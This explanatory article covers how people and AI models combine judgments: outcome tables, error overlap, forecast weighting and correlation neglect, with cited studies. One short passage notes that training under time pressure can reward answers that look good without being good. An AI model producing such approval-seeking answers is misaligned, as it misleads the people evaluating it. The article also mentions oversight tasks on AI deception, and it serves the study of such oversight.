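# Dividing Judgment Between People and AI Models According to Their Errors

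## Why the pattern of errors matters more than average accuracy

In a growing number of jobs, a person and an AI model can both judge the same case. A radiologist and an image classifier can read the same scan, and an analyst and a language model can each estimate the probability of the same election result. Researchers call it human–AI complementarity when the two together do better than the more accurate one does alone. Research on the subject began in psychology, later extended to business forecasting, and now covers medicine and the oversight of AI systems.

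Suppose two pairs of judges, each made up of a person and a model, decide 100 yes-or-no cases per pair, and all four judges are right on 80. In the first pair, the person and the model are wrong on the same 20 cases. They never disagree, so no rule for choosing between their answers can raise the pair's score above 80. In the second pair, the person's 20 errors and the model's 20 errors fall on different cases, so they disagree on 40 cases, and one of them is right each time. Always choosing the right answer would bring this pair to 100, while tossing a coin would settle half of the 40 correctly on average and leave the pair at 80. The second pair therefore needs a way of settling disagreements that is right more than half the time. If it is right on 30 of the 40, the pair reaches 90.

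All four judges have the same accuracy, so accuracy cannot be used to decide which pair is worth combining. That decision requires a joint outcome table for each pair, which counts the cases where both judges are right, only one is right, or neither is right.

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with real people in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*. Their 144 participants classified 15 distorted photographs, first alone and then with advice from one of two AI models. One model was an ordinary image classifier, and the other was trained to do well on images that people find hard. Both models got 26.66% of the photographs wrong, and the people alone got about 30% wrong. With advice from the ordinary model, people's error rate fell slightly, to 24.73%. With advice from the other model, it fell to 14.61%. However, the researchers picked the 15 photographs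 so that the two models would tie. On the full test set, the specially trained model erred more often than the ordinary one (33.75% against 26.66%). Making a model's errors different from people's can mean making more of them, and the experiment does not show whether that trade-off is worthwhile over a whole workload.

People and AI models often err on different questions, which leaves room for gains from combining their judgments. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave 3,957 questions to committees of three people and to Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The questions came from tasks such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan by an AI agent. The committees were right on 62.5% and the model on 65.3%. Choosing the right answer every time either side had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. No one has a method that chooses this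 well, and most of the difficulty lies in building a passable one.

### Improving on the person, or on both

Augmentation means that a person does better with the model than without it. Complementarity is stricter, because the combination must also do better than the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish the two in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. The distinction matters because, across the 106 experiments they reviewed, combinations on average did better than people alone but worse than the person or the model, whichever did better alone.

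*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalyzes seven clinical studies, one of which shows how this happens. Medical professionals at a hospital in Siena classified ECGs, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They were right 59% of the time alone and 66% of the time after seeing the output of a simulated AI system. The AI's own answers were right 70% of the time, so a hospital could truthfully report that its staff improved with AI even though they would have scored higher by copying every answer.

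Showing that a doctor improved with AI proves very little about the pair. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the model is more accurate than the person, the person can improve simply by deferring to it. Only a comparison with the model alone can show whether the person contributed anything. Augmentation, which requires the pair to outperform only the person alone, remains a sensible standard where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine. Where the model could decide alone, the pair needs to be compared with the model too.

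### Pooling, routing and assistance

A person and a model can work on the same cases in three basic ways, which differ in who makes the final decision.

Pooling collects separate answers from a person and a model and merges them by a fixed rule. For example, a baker deciding how many loaves to make for Saturday writes down her own estimate, then looks up the one from her sales software, and bakes the average of the two. Pooling works as intended only if she doesn't adjust the result.

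Under routing, a rule determines in each case whether the person's or the model's answer counts. A bank's fraud software might clear most card payments by itself and pass the doubtful ones to an employee, who makes the final decision on them. Whoever decided what counts as doubtful has a good deal of power.

In assistance, a person sees the model's output and then gives the final answer. Large companies usually plan sales this way. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* describes a food manufacturer whose staff changed 91% of the forecasts from their expensive software; the average across the companies in the study was 75%. Four forecasters at a retailer changed only about 8%, but they had more than 26,000 forecasts to review each week. Although the person formally has the final say on every case, in practice they can use it only on the cases they have time to look at.

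Pooling requires the person and the model to answer separately, and routing can keep their answers separate. Under assistance, the person usually sees the model's answer before deciding, so it may influence which errors the person makes.

### From Meehl's clinicians to Blattberg and Hoch's managers

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a patient, a prisoner or a student will do. A clinician can weigh the facts informally, or a formula can combine the same facts mechanically, using past rates. Meehl concluded that the formula would do at least as well.

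The formulas could be very crude. In a 1928 study that Meehl drew on, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men before the Illinois Parole Board by rating each of 21 factors, such as whether they had ever held a job, as zero or one and adding up the ratings. Predictions from this score that a man was unlikely to violate parole were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Predictions that a man was likely to violate it were right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score produced a prediction for every man.

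Later reviews had similar results. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, cites a 2000 review of 136 comparisons between mechanical methods and clinicians. Mechanical methods were ahead by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and clinicians were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%.

Recht argues that this follows almost by definition from how the comparison is set up. There are only a few possible outcomes, both sides use the same machine-readable data, and the score is an average over many cases. If several people have identical recorded facts, the data gives no basis for treating them differently, so the best policy is to give them all the answer with the best average score for that group. A statistical rule does this, provided the future resembles the past. A clinician who departs from the rule using the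 same data can only do worse on average. So when there are few possible answers and the relevant facts are recorded, we should expect the model to do better, and a person who reviews the same record to add little.

Meehl himself recognized an exception, in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies on a Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly reject the 90%, because the formula doesn't include that fact. The case suggests that people will occasionally correct a formula using information outside its data. Meehl accepted that clinicians might well notice unusual facts, but he did not take their word for how often they could make such corrections. He thought their guesses should be scored like any other prediction.

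Campagner and colleagues give an exact condition for when a person and a model together outperform the model alone. They assume that the model is more accurate than the person, and that the final answer differs from the model's only where the person disagreed with it. Each time the person overrides the model, the combined score rises one point above the model's if the person is right and falls one point if the person is wrong. The combination therefore beats the model if and only if the overrides are right more often than they are wrong. In the Siena study, when the medical staff kept their own answer against the AI's, they were right 71 times and wrong 102 times, so they corrected many of the AI's errors but introduced more.

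Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared managers, simple statistical models and combinations of the two in five business forecasting situations. Managers and models were about equally accurate, and the combination beat both in all five situations. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09 over the better single source, a gain of 16%. They also examined giving equal weight to the model's and the manager's forecasts. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, reports that the managers' forecasts in the 1990 study explained on average a quarter of the variation that the model had left unexplained.

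This need not contradict Meehl. His comparison gave both sides the same facts, whereas managers forecasting for their own companies could also use whatever they had heard that week. Forecasts are also numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, so if the manager is too high and the model too low, their average can be closer to the truth even when nobody knows who erred in which direction. The finding suggests that the model will use the recorded history consistently, the person will add outside news, and a mixture of their forecasts will beat either alone as long as their errors are not in the same direction.

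That condition may be harder to meet now than in 1990. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models do not naturally show the required pattern of errors on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks. Prompts meant to make the models err in the opposite direction from people had limited effect.

### Where different errors come from

Hemmer and colleagues trace the differences between human and model errors to the information each side has and what each can do with it, which depends largely on training. Lapses and incentives also matter.

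One experiment used house prices to test whether people can improve on a model's estimates when they have information it lacks. A statistical model estimated the prices of 15 houses from the street, the city, the floor area and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Its average error was about $163,000. Some participants saw the same data as the model, while others also saw a photograph of the house. Each participant made an estimate, saw the model's figure and then gave a final estimate. Without the photograph, the final estimates were off by about $160,000 on average, which was not a significant improvement on the model. With the photograph, they were off by about $148,000, which was a significant improvement, even though these participants' unaided estimates had been off by about $200,000. A clearly less accurate judge can therefore improve on a more accurate one by seeing something relevant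 that the other cannot.

People can lose this kind of advantage. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed electronic health records, so the model's input may already include facts that once reached only the clinician. A person who still corrects for a fact the model already has counts it twice, which Feddersen lists among the known hazards of adjusting forecasts. Anyone who relies on people to supply missing facts has to keep checking which facts the model still lacks.

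Training makes errors differ even when the information is the same. A model learns patterns from a very large set of examples and can detect variations too small for a person to notice. A person learns a task from a few tries and brings to it a lifetime of other experience and some bad habits. Human forecasters tend to see patterns in random fluctuations and project them forward. Hemmer and colleagues' experiment with two image classifiers shows that developers can deliberately influence how training makes errors differ. Differences in training also matter to whether a second model could replace the person. Shi and colleagues measured how far two judges tend to err on the same questions, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A person and a model scored 0.41, while Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini, which come from competing companies, scored 0.60.

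Lapses are errors that a judge would not make on a better day. A tired reader misses a shadow at the end of a shift that they would have caught in the morning. A language model does not tire, but it may answer a question differently when someone rewords or repeats it. Shi and colleagues sample several answers to the same question and treat the degree of agreement among them as a sign of confidence. There is little reason to expect a person's fatigue and a model's inconsistency to cause errors on the same cases, so a second judge of the other kind will catch many lapses. But rest also reduces the reader's lapses, and taking the most common of five answers can reduce the model's. If the two differ only in their lapses, combining them may take more work than these simpler fixes.

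Incentives bias judgments in a consistent direction. Feddersen's review describes managers who change a forecast to show that they have looked at it, or to please colleagues who like smooth curves, and departments that push figures up or down for their own reasons. A model's training can also reward the wrong thing. Shi and colleagues warn that when human evaluators work under time pressure, training can reward answers that look good without being good. People are poorly placed to correct these errors, because the errors survived training by winning human approval.

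## How to measure which errors each side makes

To fill in a joint outcome table, someone has to collect cases, establish the right answers, and have the person and the model judge every case separately. The arithmetic afterwards is simple. Most of the care has to go into collecting the cases, because no formula can correct for a badly chosen set.

### Collecting cases and judgments

The cases should be a random sample of the work that the person and the model will do, because accuracy depends on the mix of cases. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 people and four AI models on real and AI-generated photographs of the kind that customers send in with a complaint, such as a dented car or spoiled food. The models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest image generator. If one photograph in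 a hundred comes from that generator and the rest are real, a model like this is right 99% of the time. If six in seven come from it, which was the share of fakes in the study's collection, the model is right 19% of the time, so an insurer who relied on an accuracy figure from someone else's test could be off by 80 points.

The right answers should come from a source that neither the people nor the model influenced, such as a later biopsy or a published election result. When no such source exists, researchers usually use a panel of experts, which can favor one side.

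The person and the model then judge every case without seeing each other's answers, so that an error one copied from the other isn't counted as one they both made independently. Each should have the information they would have at work, even if it differs. If a doctor would normally talk to the patient, a test without that conversation will understate what the doctor adds. The number of people judging each case also affects the results. Shi and colleagues at first overestimated how well unaided people did on one task because about seven people had voted on each question instead of three.

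### A worked example

Suppose an insurance office has 1,000 old claims and now knows which were valid. A clerk and a model each judge every claim valid or invalid. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk right | 700 | 80 | 780 |
| Clerk wrong | 150 | 70 | 220 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The model's accuracy is 85% and the clerk's is 78%, so the model is the better single source. The other measures follow the definitions that Shi and colleagues use:

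- Correction opportunity: 80 / 1,000 = 8%
- Override risk: 150 / 1,000 = 15%
- Oracle ceiling: (700 + 150 + 80) / 1,000 = 93%

The ceiling is 8 points above the model's accuracy, a gap equal to the correction opportunity. Someone who starts from the model's answers can improve on them only in the 80 claims that the clerk alone got right, and someone who starts from the clerk's answers only in the 150 that the model alone got right. Both can reach at most 93%. The greatest possible gain over the better single source is therefore always the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

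The clerk and the model disagree on 230 claims, and always following the model settles 150 of them correctly, or 65%. The office therefore gains only if its rule for choosing between them settles more than 65% correctly. A rule that settled 60% correctly would beat a coin toss but leave the office worse off than using the model alone.

The table also shows how often the clerk and the model are wrong on the same claims. The clerk is wrong on 22% of all claims. If the clerk's errors were unrelated to the model's, the clerk would also be wrong on 22% of the model's 150 errors, which is 33 claims. In fact, they share 70 errors. With unrelated errors and the same accuracies, the clerk would have corrected 117 of the model's errors instead of 80, and the ceiling would have been 96.7%.

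The phi coefficient is the scale that Shi and colleagues used for this overlap, with 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. It's calculated by multiplying the two cells where the judges are both right or both wrong, subtracting the product of the other two cells, and dividing by the square root of the product of the four totals:

phi = (700 × 70 − 150 × 80) / √(850 × 150 × 780 × 220) ≈ 0.25

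Phi is awkward for comparing pairs whose accuracies differ. If the clerk had made all 150 of the model's errors, the clerk could not have corrected any of them, yet phi would have been only 0.79 because the clerk would also have made 70 errors that the model did not. Anyone deciding whether a combination is worth building should look at the opportunity and the risk first, then use phi to understand where they come from.

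### Breaking the table down by type of case

An overall table can hide a division of labor that is easy to set up. Suppose 200 of the claims are handwritten and 800 are typed:

| | All claims | Handwritten | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 110 | 590 |
| Only the model right | 150 | 15 | 135 |
| Only the clerk right | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Model's accuracy | 85% | 62.5% | 90.6% |
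| Clerk's accuracy | 78% | 82.5% | 76.9% |

If the clerk decides the handwritten claims and the model decides the typed ones, they get 165 + 725 = 890 right, or 89%. This achieves half of the possible gain, and nobody has to compare conflicting answers.

Real data can split just as sharply. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a joint outcome table for each of its datasets, and in one of them, a deception-detection test called Hidden Agenda, people and the AI hardly ever erred on the same items. But anyone who sorts cases in enough ways will find a type of case on which the person comes out ahead by chance. It's safer to choose the types before looking at the results, or to check the pattern on fresh cases.

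Guessing can also make the correction opportunity within one type look large. In the study of fake photographs, people were right on 48.5% of the images from the hardest generator, while the models caught almost none. Randomly labeling half of all images "fake" would have caught about as many of these fakes, but it would also have rejected half of the genuine photographs. The breakdown should therefore include a group of real photographs alongside each group of fakes, so that guessing shows up as errors.

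### Reliable errors and chance errors

Some of the model's errors happen by chance, and another run would often correct them. Others are wrong answers that the model gives on every run, and only a different judge can correct those. Running the model only once per claim puts both kinds of error in the same cell of the table.

This affects how much the clerk adds. If 30 of the 80 claims that only the clerk got right were chance errors by the model, repeated runs could fix most of them with little extra work, and the clerk's contribution would be closer to 5% than to 8%. Chance errors also lower phi, so two judges with the same blind spots can look fairly independent if both also make many chance errors.

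*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models six times on each of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four, each made up of an original and three variants with different names, order or layout. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, they met a stricter standard, four correct runs on all four questions in a group, for 85.8% of groups. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on every run, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

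The balance between reliable errors, which recur on every run, and occasional ones varies a great deal from model to model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four runs and 97.5% right all four times, so nearly all its errors were reliable and running it again would barely help. For GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model from the same company, the figures were 85.4% and 60.9%, so an office using it should try repeated runs before hiring anyone to check the answers.

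Rewording a case is another useful test, because a model may reliably answer one version of a question and fail another. Among the 12 best models, most groups of four variants with any failure had failures on only one variant, and different models tended to fail the same one. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few errors. Such errors recur when someone repeats the question but often disappear when someone rewords it, so they can look accidental. A second model would probably miss them too, so it is worth trying a person on these cases.

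Kelly and colleagues also found that 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Lowering the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cut its score for consistent answers by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 on visual ones. People were right on 84% of the visual questions and 76% of the mathematical ones, while the models were right on 83% and 98%. People and models answered different sets of questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable, but that order was reversed, which suggests that sorting cases by type could work well here.

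People make chance errors too, and few studies separate these from the errors they make consistently. In this study, four people answered each original question, and a reviewer attributed nearly all of their wrong answers to the people rather than to unclear questions. But nobody answered the same question twice, so we can't tell which errors they would repeat. An office could find out more by slipping 50 old claims back into the clerk's pile a month later.

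### Testing whether experts add information

In the insurance example, the model is right in 65% of disagreements. Without other information, the office should follow the model every time, so the clerk's answers would never change a decision. But they would still help a manager judge how far to trust the model. When the clerk and the model agree, they are right on 700 of 770 claims, or 91%. A manager who sees only the model's answer can be 85% sure of it, while one who also sees the clerk's answer can be 91% sure when the two agree and 65% sure when they disagree.

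In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a way to detect such information when it comes from facts that the model lacks. They studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had decided whether to admit each patient to the hospital, a decision that could instead have been based on a standard risk score calculated from nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine facts and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond those facts, the swaps would make the decisions more accurate as often as less accurate.

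In most of the 1,000 identical pairs, swapping the decisions made no difference, because the doctors had decided the same way for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. Swapping increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in 2. Chance almost never produces a split that uneven, so the doctors must have been using information outside the score, perhaps whether a patient was on blood thinners. Yet their decisions were right only 55% of the time, while admitting every patient with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. A hospital that compared only accuracy would have concluded that the doctors had nothing to contribute. However, the test does not measure how much their information is worth, and the pairs in which it mattered were fairly rare.

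A related method is to find cases that a whole set of models cannot tell apart. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) tested eight leading chest X-ray models on 500 images for signs of a collapsed lung. Overall, the models and three radiologists were about equally good. All eight models answered "positive" on 148 of the images, so their answers could not separate the sick from the healthy within that group. The radiologists could do so to some extent. One cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients in the group while still recognizing 84.0% of the sick ones.

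The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients were sick, so answering "positive" every time would be right 106 times. This radiologist was right 107 times, a gain of one patient. The radiologist did provide information, and it would matter more to a hospital where false alarms lead to expensive or risky treatment. The radiologists also saw only the X-ray, so a doctor who had examined the patient might add more.

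Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much useful information one side has that the other lacks. They use past cases to learn how a model's predictions relate to the outcomes, and calculate the best result that anyone could achieve from those predictions alone. Then they repeat the calculation with the person's judgments added. The difference between the two results is the most that the person could add to the model's predictions. Starting with the person's judgments and adding the model's predictions gives the most that the model could add.

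In the chest X-ray data, radiologists' written reports and each of five models provided information that the other lacked. For deepfake videos, the model's predictions held about 65% of the information available for telling real videos from fake ones, compared with about 15% for people's judgments. When people could see the model's predictions, their decisions still held only about 30%, so they failed to use much of that information. The method can also identify what each side overlooks. For example, paying attention to whether a face flickered would have improved people's judgments more than the model's.

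### How many cases to collect

For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error on a share p is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases. To estimate an opportunity of 8% to within two points, the office needs

n = 1.96² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.02² ≈ 707

or about 700 cases. Getting to within one point takes four times as many, about 2,800. Breaking the table down by type uses up cases quickly. Among the 200 handwritten claims, the opportunity is 27.5%, give or take 6 points.

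Some published tables are far smaller. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares an AI system with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 pitches for management research. Both were right on 24 pitches, only the AI on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. The AI was therefore right on 62.9% overall, and the oracle ceiling was 77.5%. Phi is about 0.03, so the errors were almost unrelated. This looks very promising for a combination, but the correction opportunity of 14.6% has a margin of about 7 points either way, so the true figure could be half as large.

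Establishing the right answers is often the most expensive step, but yes-or-no cases require fewer of them because the opportunity and the risk depend only on the cases where the person and the model disagree. The insurance office could have an auditor check the 230 claims on which they disagree instead of all 1,000, plus a sample of the others to learn how often both are wrong.

The disagreement rate is useful even before the auditor starts. The opportunity and the risk add up to 23% in this example, so the smaller of the two can be at most 11.5%. If a person and a model disagree on only 2% of cases, no way of choosing between their answers can gain more than one percentage point over the better single source. The office could measure the disagreement rate in an afternoon and drop the idea if the rate were that low.

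### What can distort the results

In the X-ray study by Alur and colleagues, the majority vote of five radiologists counted as the correct answer, and three other radiologists took the test. Keeping the groups separate meant that no one was graded against their own vote. But radiologists have similar training, so the majority can make a mistake that is common in the profession. A radiologist who makes the same mistake is then marked right, and a model that avoids it is marked wrong, which inflates the correction opportunity. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their answers from two blood tests.

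Random mistakes in the answer key mainly make the two judges' errors look more alike. If the auditor recorded the wrong answer for 5% of the insurance claims, about 35 claims that the clerk and the model had both judged correctly would count as shared errors. Phi would rise from 0.25 to 0.33, and the oracle ceiling would fall from 93% to about 90%. It's worth rechecking a sample of the cases that both supposedly got wrong before concluding that a person and a model have the same blind spots.

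Choosing cases because a model failed them also distorts the comparison. If the office tested its clerk on the model's 150 errors, the clerk would get 80 right and the model none, and the weaker judge would look far better. *Humanity's First Exam* has a milder form of this problem. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a trial panel had failed it at least once, and they dropped groups whose original question fewer than three of four people could solve. Both filters favor questions that people get right and models get wrong. That suits a study of models' weak points, and most of the models in the final test came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions. But the exam's error rates aren't a sound basis for predicting how often a person would correct a model in everyday work. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which presents 2,876 visual questions, argues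 for establishing what people can solve without regard to how models perform.

Finally, the table counts every error equally, but some do much more harm than others. About 42% of the patients with gut bleeding had an outcome that justified admission. Out of every 1,000 patients, the doctors sent home about 4 who needed the hospital and admitted about 440 who did not. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have missed about 113 and admitted about 93 unnecessarily. The score makes fewer than half as many errors in total, but it is the better choice only if missing a patient is less than about three times as bad as an unnecessary admission. The doctors evidently thought it was much worse than that.

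When one error is this much worse than the other, it helps to fill in separate tables for cases where the right answer is yes and cases where it is no, and to weight each error by how bad it is. This can change whose answer should count. Guo and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella, where getting wet is a loss of 100 and carrying an umbrella needlessly is a loss of 50. With those losses, it makes sense to take one whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. Suppose the model approves a claim, the clerk objects, and paying an invalid claim is likewise twice as bad as refusing a valid one. If the clerk is right in 35% of such disagreements, the same rate as in the whole table, the office should refuse the claim, even though the model is probably right.

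## Averaging human and model forecasts

Suppose a baker expects to sell 130 loaves on Saturday, her sales software forecasts 100, and she averages the two to get 115. If customers buy 112, her forecast is 18 too high and the software's is 12 too low, but the average is only 3 too high. If customers buy 95, both forecasts are too high, and the average misses by 20 while the software misses by only 5.

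Over many Saturdays, averaging can improve accuracy even if the person and the model usually err in the same direction, because the more accurate forecaster changes from week to week. The size of the improvement depends on how large each forecaster's errors are and how strongly the two sets of errors are correlated.

### The best weights

Assume that neither forecaster is too high or too low on average. Let s_P be the spread (standard deviation) of the baker's errors, s_M the spread of the software's, and ρ the correlation between them. If the baker's forecast gets weight w and the software's gets 1 − w, the error of the mix is w times her error plus 1 − w times the software's. Squaring this and averaging over many Saturdays gives the variance of the mix:

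V = w²s_P² + (1 − w)²s_M² + 2w(1 − w)ρs_Ps_M

The variance is lowest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which gives the baker's best weight:

w* = (s_M² − ρs_Ps_M) / (s_P² + s_M² − 2ρs_Ps_M)

Putting this weight back into the first formula gives the lowest variance that any mix can reach:

V* = s_P²s_M²(1 − ρ²) / (s_P² + s_M² − 2ρs_Ps_M)

Bates and Granger set out this approach in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), and researchers who mix human and model forecasts still build on it.

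Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is 1.2 dozen loaves for the baker and 1.0 for the software. The software's errors have a variance of 1.00, so a mix of the two forecasts improves on the software alone only if its errors have a lower variance.

| Error correlation | Baker's best weight | Variance with the best weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
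| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

If their errors are unrelated, the best mix gives the baker 41% of the weight even though she is less accurate, and its error variance is 41% lower than the software's. At a correlation of 0.5, most of that reduction disappears. Above about 0.65, an equal average is worse than the software alone. The baker's best weight falls to zero at about 0.83 (the software's spread divided by hers) and is negative beyond that. In that range, if her forecast is higher than the software's, the software's is probably too high as well, so the best mix is below both. Few people have enough data to rely on a negative weight, so it's safer to leave her forecast out.

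An easier check doesn't need the correlation. Let D be the average squared difference between the two forecasts, and let G be the weaker forecaster's mean squared error minus the better one's. The best weight for the weaker forecaster is then ½(1 − G/D). This is positive only if D is larger than G, and an equal average beats the better forecaster only if D is more than twice G. In the baker's case, G is 1.44 − 1.00 = 0.44. She can calculate D before the shop opens because, like the disagreement rate for yes-or-no cases, it doesn't depend on outcomes.

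Weights don't need to be exact. A weight that is off by some amount raises the mean squared error by D times the square of that amount. At a correlation of 0.5, using equal weights instead of 0.32 and 0.68 raises the error by only about 0.04. Someone with twenty past forecasts could easily misjudge the best weight by more than 0.18, the difference here, so equal weights are a sensible start when the two sides are about equally accurate, but not when one is clearly worse.

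### Averaging probabilities

Forecasts of events are usually probabilities, which researchers usually grade with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Because the Brier score is a mean squared error, the check with D and G works for probabilities too.

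Error correlation is harder to interpret for probability forecasts, and the phi coefficient doesn't apply to them. If a person gives an event a 70% chance, a model gives it 75%, and it doesn't happen, both have a large error in the same direction, however different their reasoning was. Surprising outcomes alone therefore produce high correlations. When two forecasters have equal Brier scores, averaging their forecasts can still improve the score a little even if their errors have a correlation of 0.9.

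Averaging can also understate the combined evidence behind two forecasts, especially when the person and the model have separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are unrelated, the chance is 83%. Someone who averaged the two 6.5% estimates would still get 6.5% and send the patient home.

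Most pairs of forecasters share some evidence, so the right forecast lies between their average and the much more extreme figure that would be justified if their evidence were independent. A common method is to average the forecasts, then push the result away from 50% by an amount that worked well on past questions. Language models often need this adjustment even on their own. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that models hedge, for example by answering 60% when something like 85% would be justified. Averaging a hedging model's forecasts with a well-calibrated person's pulls the person's forecasts toward 50%, so it's worth correcting the model first.

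### Mistaking agreement for confirmation

The best weights already allow for shared errors, but a person who combines two forecasts in their head may not. Suppose an analyst reads a poll and gives a candidate a 65% chance of winning. A model also gives 65%, so the analyst goes up to 75%. If the model relied on the same poll, its agreement adds little new evidence, and the analyst has counted the poll twice. Treating sources as independent when they share evidence is called correlation neglect, and several experiments have found that people do it.

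Amin and colleagues work out when this makes a person worse off with AI than without it. In their model, the person and the AI each hold some clues from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The amount of information in a source is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let p₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, p_H the precision of the person's clues, and p_A that of the AI's. A person with correlation neglect weights each source by its precision, as if no clue appeared twice. Their mean squared error is then

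1/T + 2λp_A/T², where T = p₀ + p_H + p_A

The first term is the error the person would have if all the AI's clues were new to them, and the second is the error added by the overlap. For comparison, the person alone has an error of 1/(p₀ + p_H), and the AI alone has an error of 1/(p₀ + p_A).

If p₀ = p_H = 1, the person alone has an error of 0.50. Suppose they also see a forecast from an AI that has half their precision, and they already have two-thirds of the AI's clues. Allowing for this overlap would lower their error to 0.48, but ignoring it would raise their error to 0.51. They would then have done better without the AI's forecast, even though the AI has some clues they lack.

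What happens as the AI improves depends on the overlap:

- If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps. The person with AI does best until the AI becomes good enough to do better alone. With an overlap of 0.45 and the same person, that happens when the AI's precision reaches about 1.55 times the person's.
- If the overlap is between one half and an upper limit, a weak AI does harm. With an overlap of two-thirds, the person does best alone until the AI reaches 0.67 times their precision. The two do best together from there to about 1.11 times, and after that the AI does best alone.
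- If the overlap is above the upper limit, the two together are never the best choice. The person should decide alone until the AI is more accurate, and then the AI should decide alone.

The upper limit is ½ + p_H/(2(p₀ + p_H)), or 0.75 in this example. A person who combined the sources correctly would always add something, so in this theoretical model the AI does best alone only because people misuse its advice. This is a good argument for combining the sources with a fixed rule whose weights are fitted to past cases. However, the thresholds come from theory, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real jobs to future work. They expect the overlap to stay fairly stable as AI models improve, because a better model draws more clues from the same pool. It would change if the AI gained access to new kinds of data.

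### When the model's accuracy is unknown

Fitting weights requires past forecasts with known outcomes. A scientist who asks a new model which experiments will succeed can collect hundreds of predictions in an afternoon, but may need years to learn how accurate they were. Byun and Wilder ask in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* when the scientist can be sure of gaining from the model without those outcomes.

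In their basic setup, the person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how the model's forecasts relate to their own. The person doesn't know how closely the model's forecasts follow the truth, but is willing to assume a minimum. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance (a measure of how strongly two quantities move together) between the model's forecasts and the outcomes. Let γ be the highest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the model's. Finally, let u be the share of the variation in outcomes that the person's forecasts leave unexplained. Some positive weight on the model is then certain to help if and only if

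γ < δ × u

If the person's and the model's errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, γ is zero or negative, and any minimum above zero is enough. The person can move their forecast slightly in the direction of the part of the model's forecast that their own doesn't predict. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the condition is harder to meet, especially for an expert. Suppose outcomes have a variance of 1 and δ is 0.4. A person who explains half the variation can tolerate a shared error of up to 0.2, while one who explains three-quarters can tolerate only 0.1.

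This condition guarantees only augmentation, so the model alone might still do better than the mix. The difficulty also mostly disappears once outcomes are available. A person who knows how the model's forecasts relate to the truth can use any information the model adds to improve the mix, even when the person's errors and the model's are positively correlated.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and model errors in two sets of forecasts. For forecasts of the effects found in 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation between people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was 0.22. For forecasts from ForecastBench, a public test of how well AI systems predict events, the correlation between experts and GPT-5 was 0.96.

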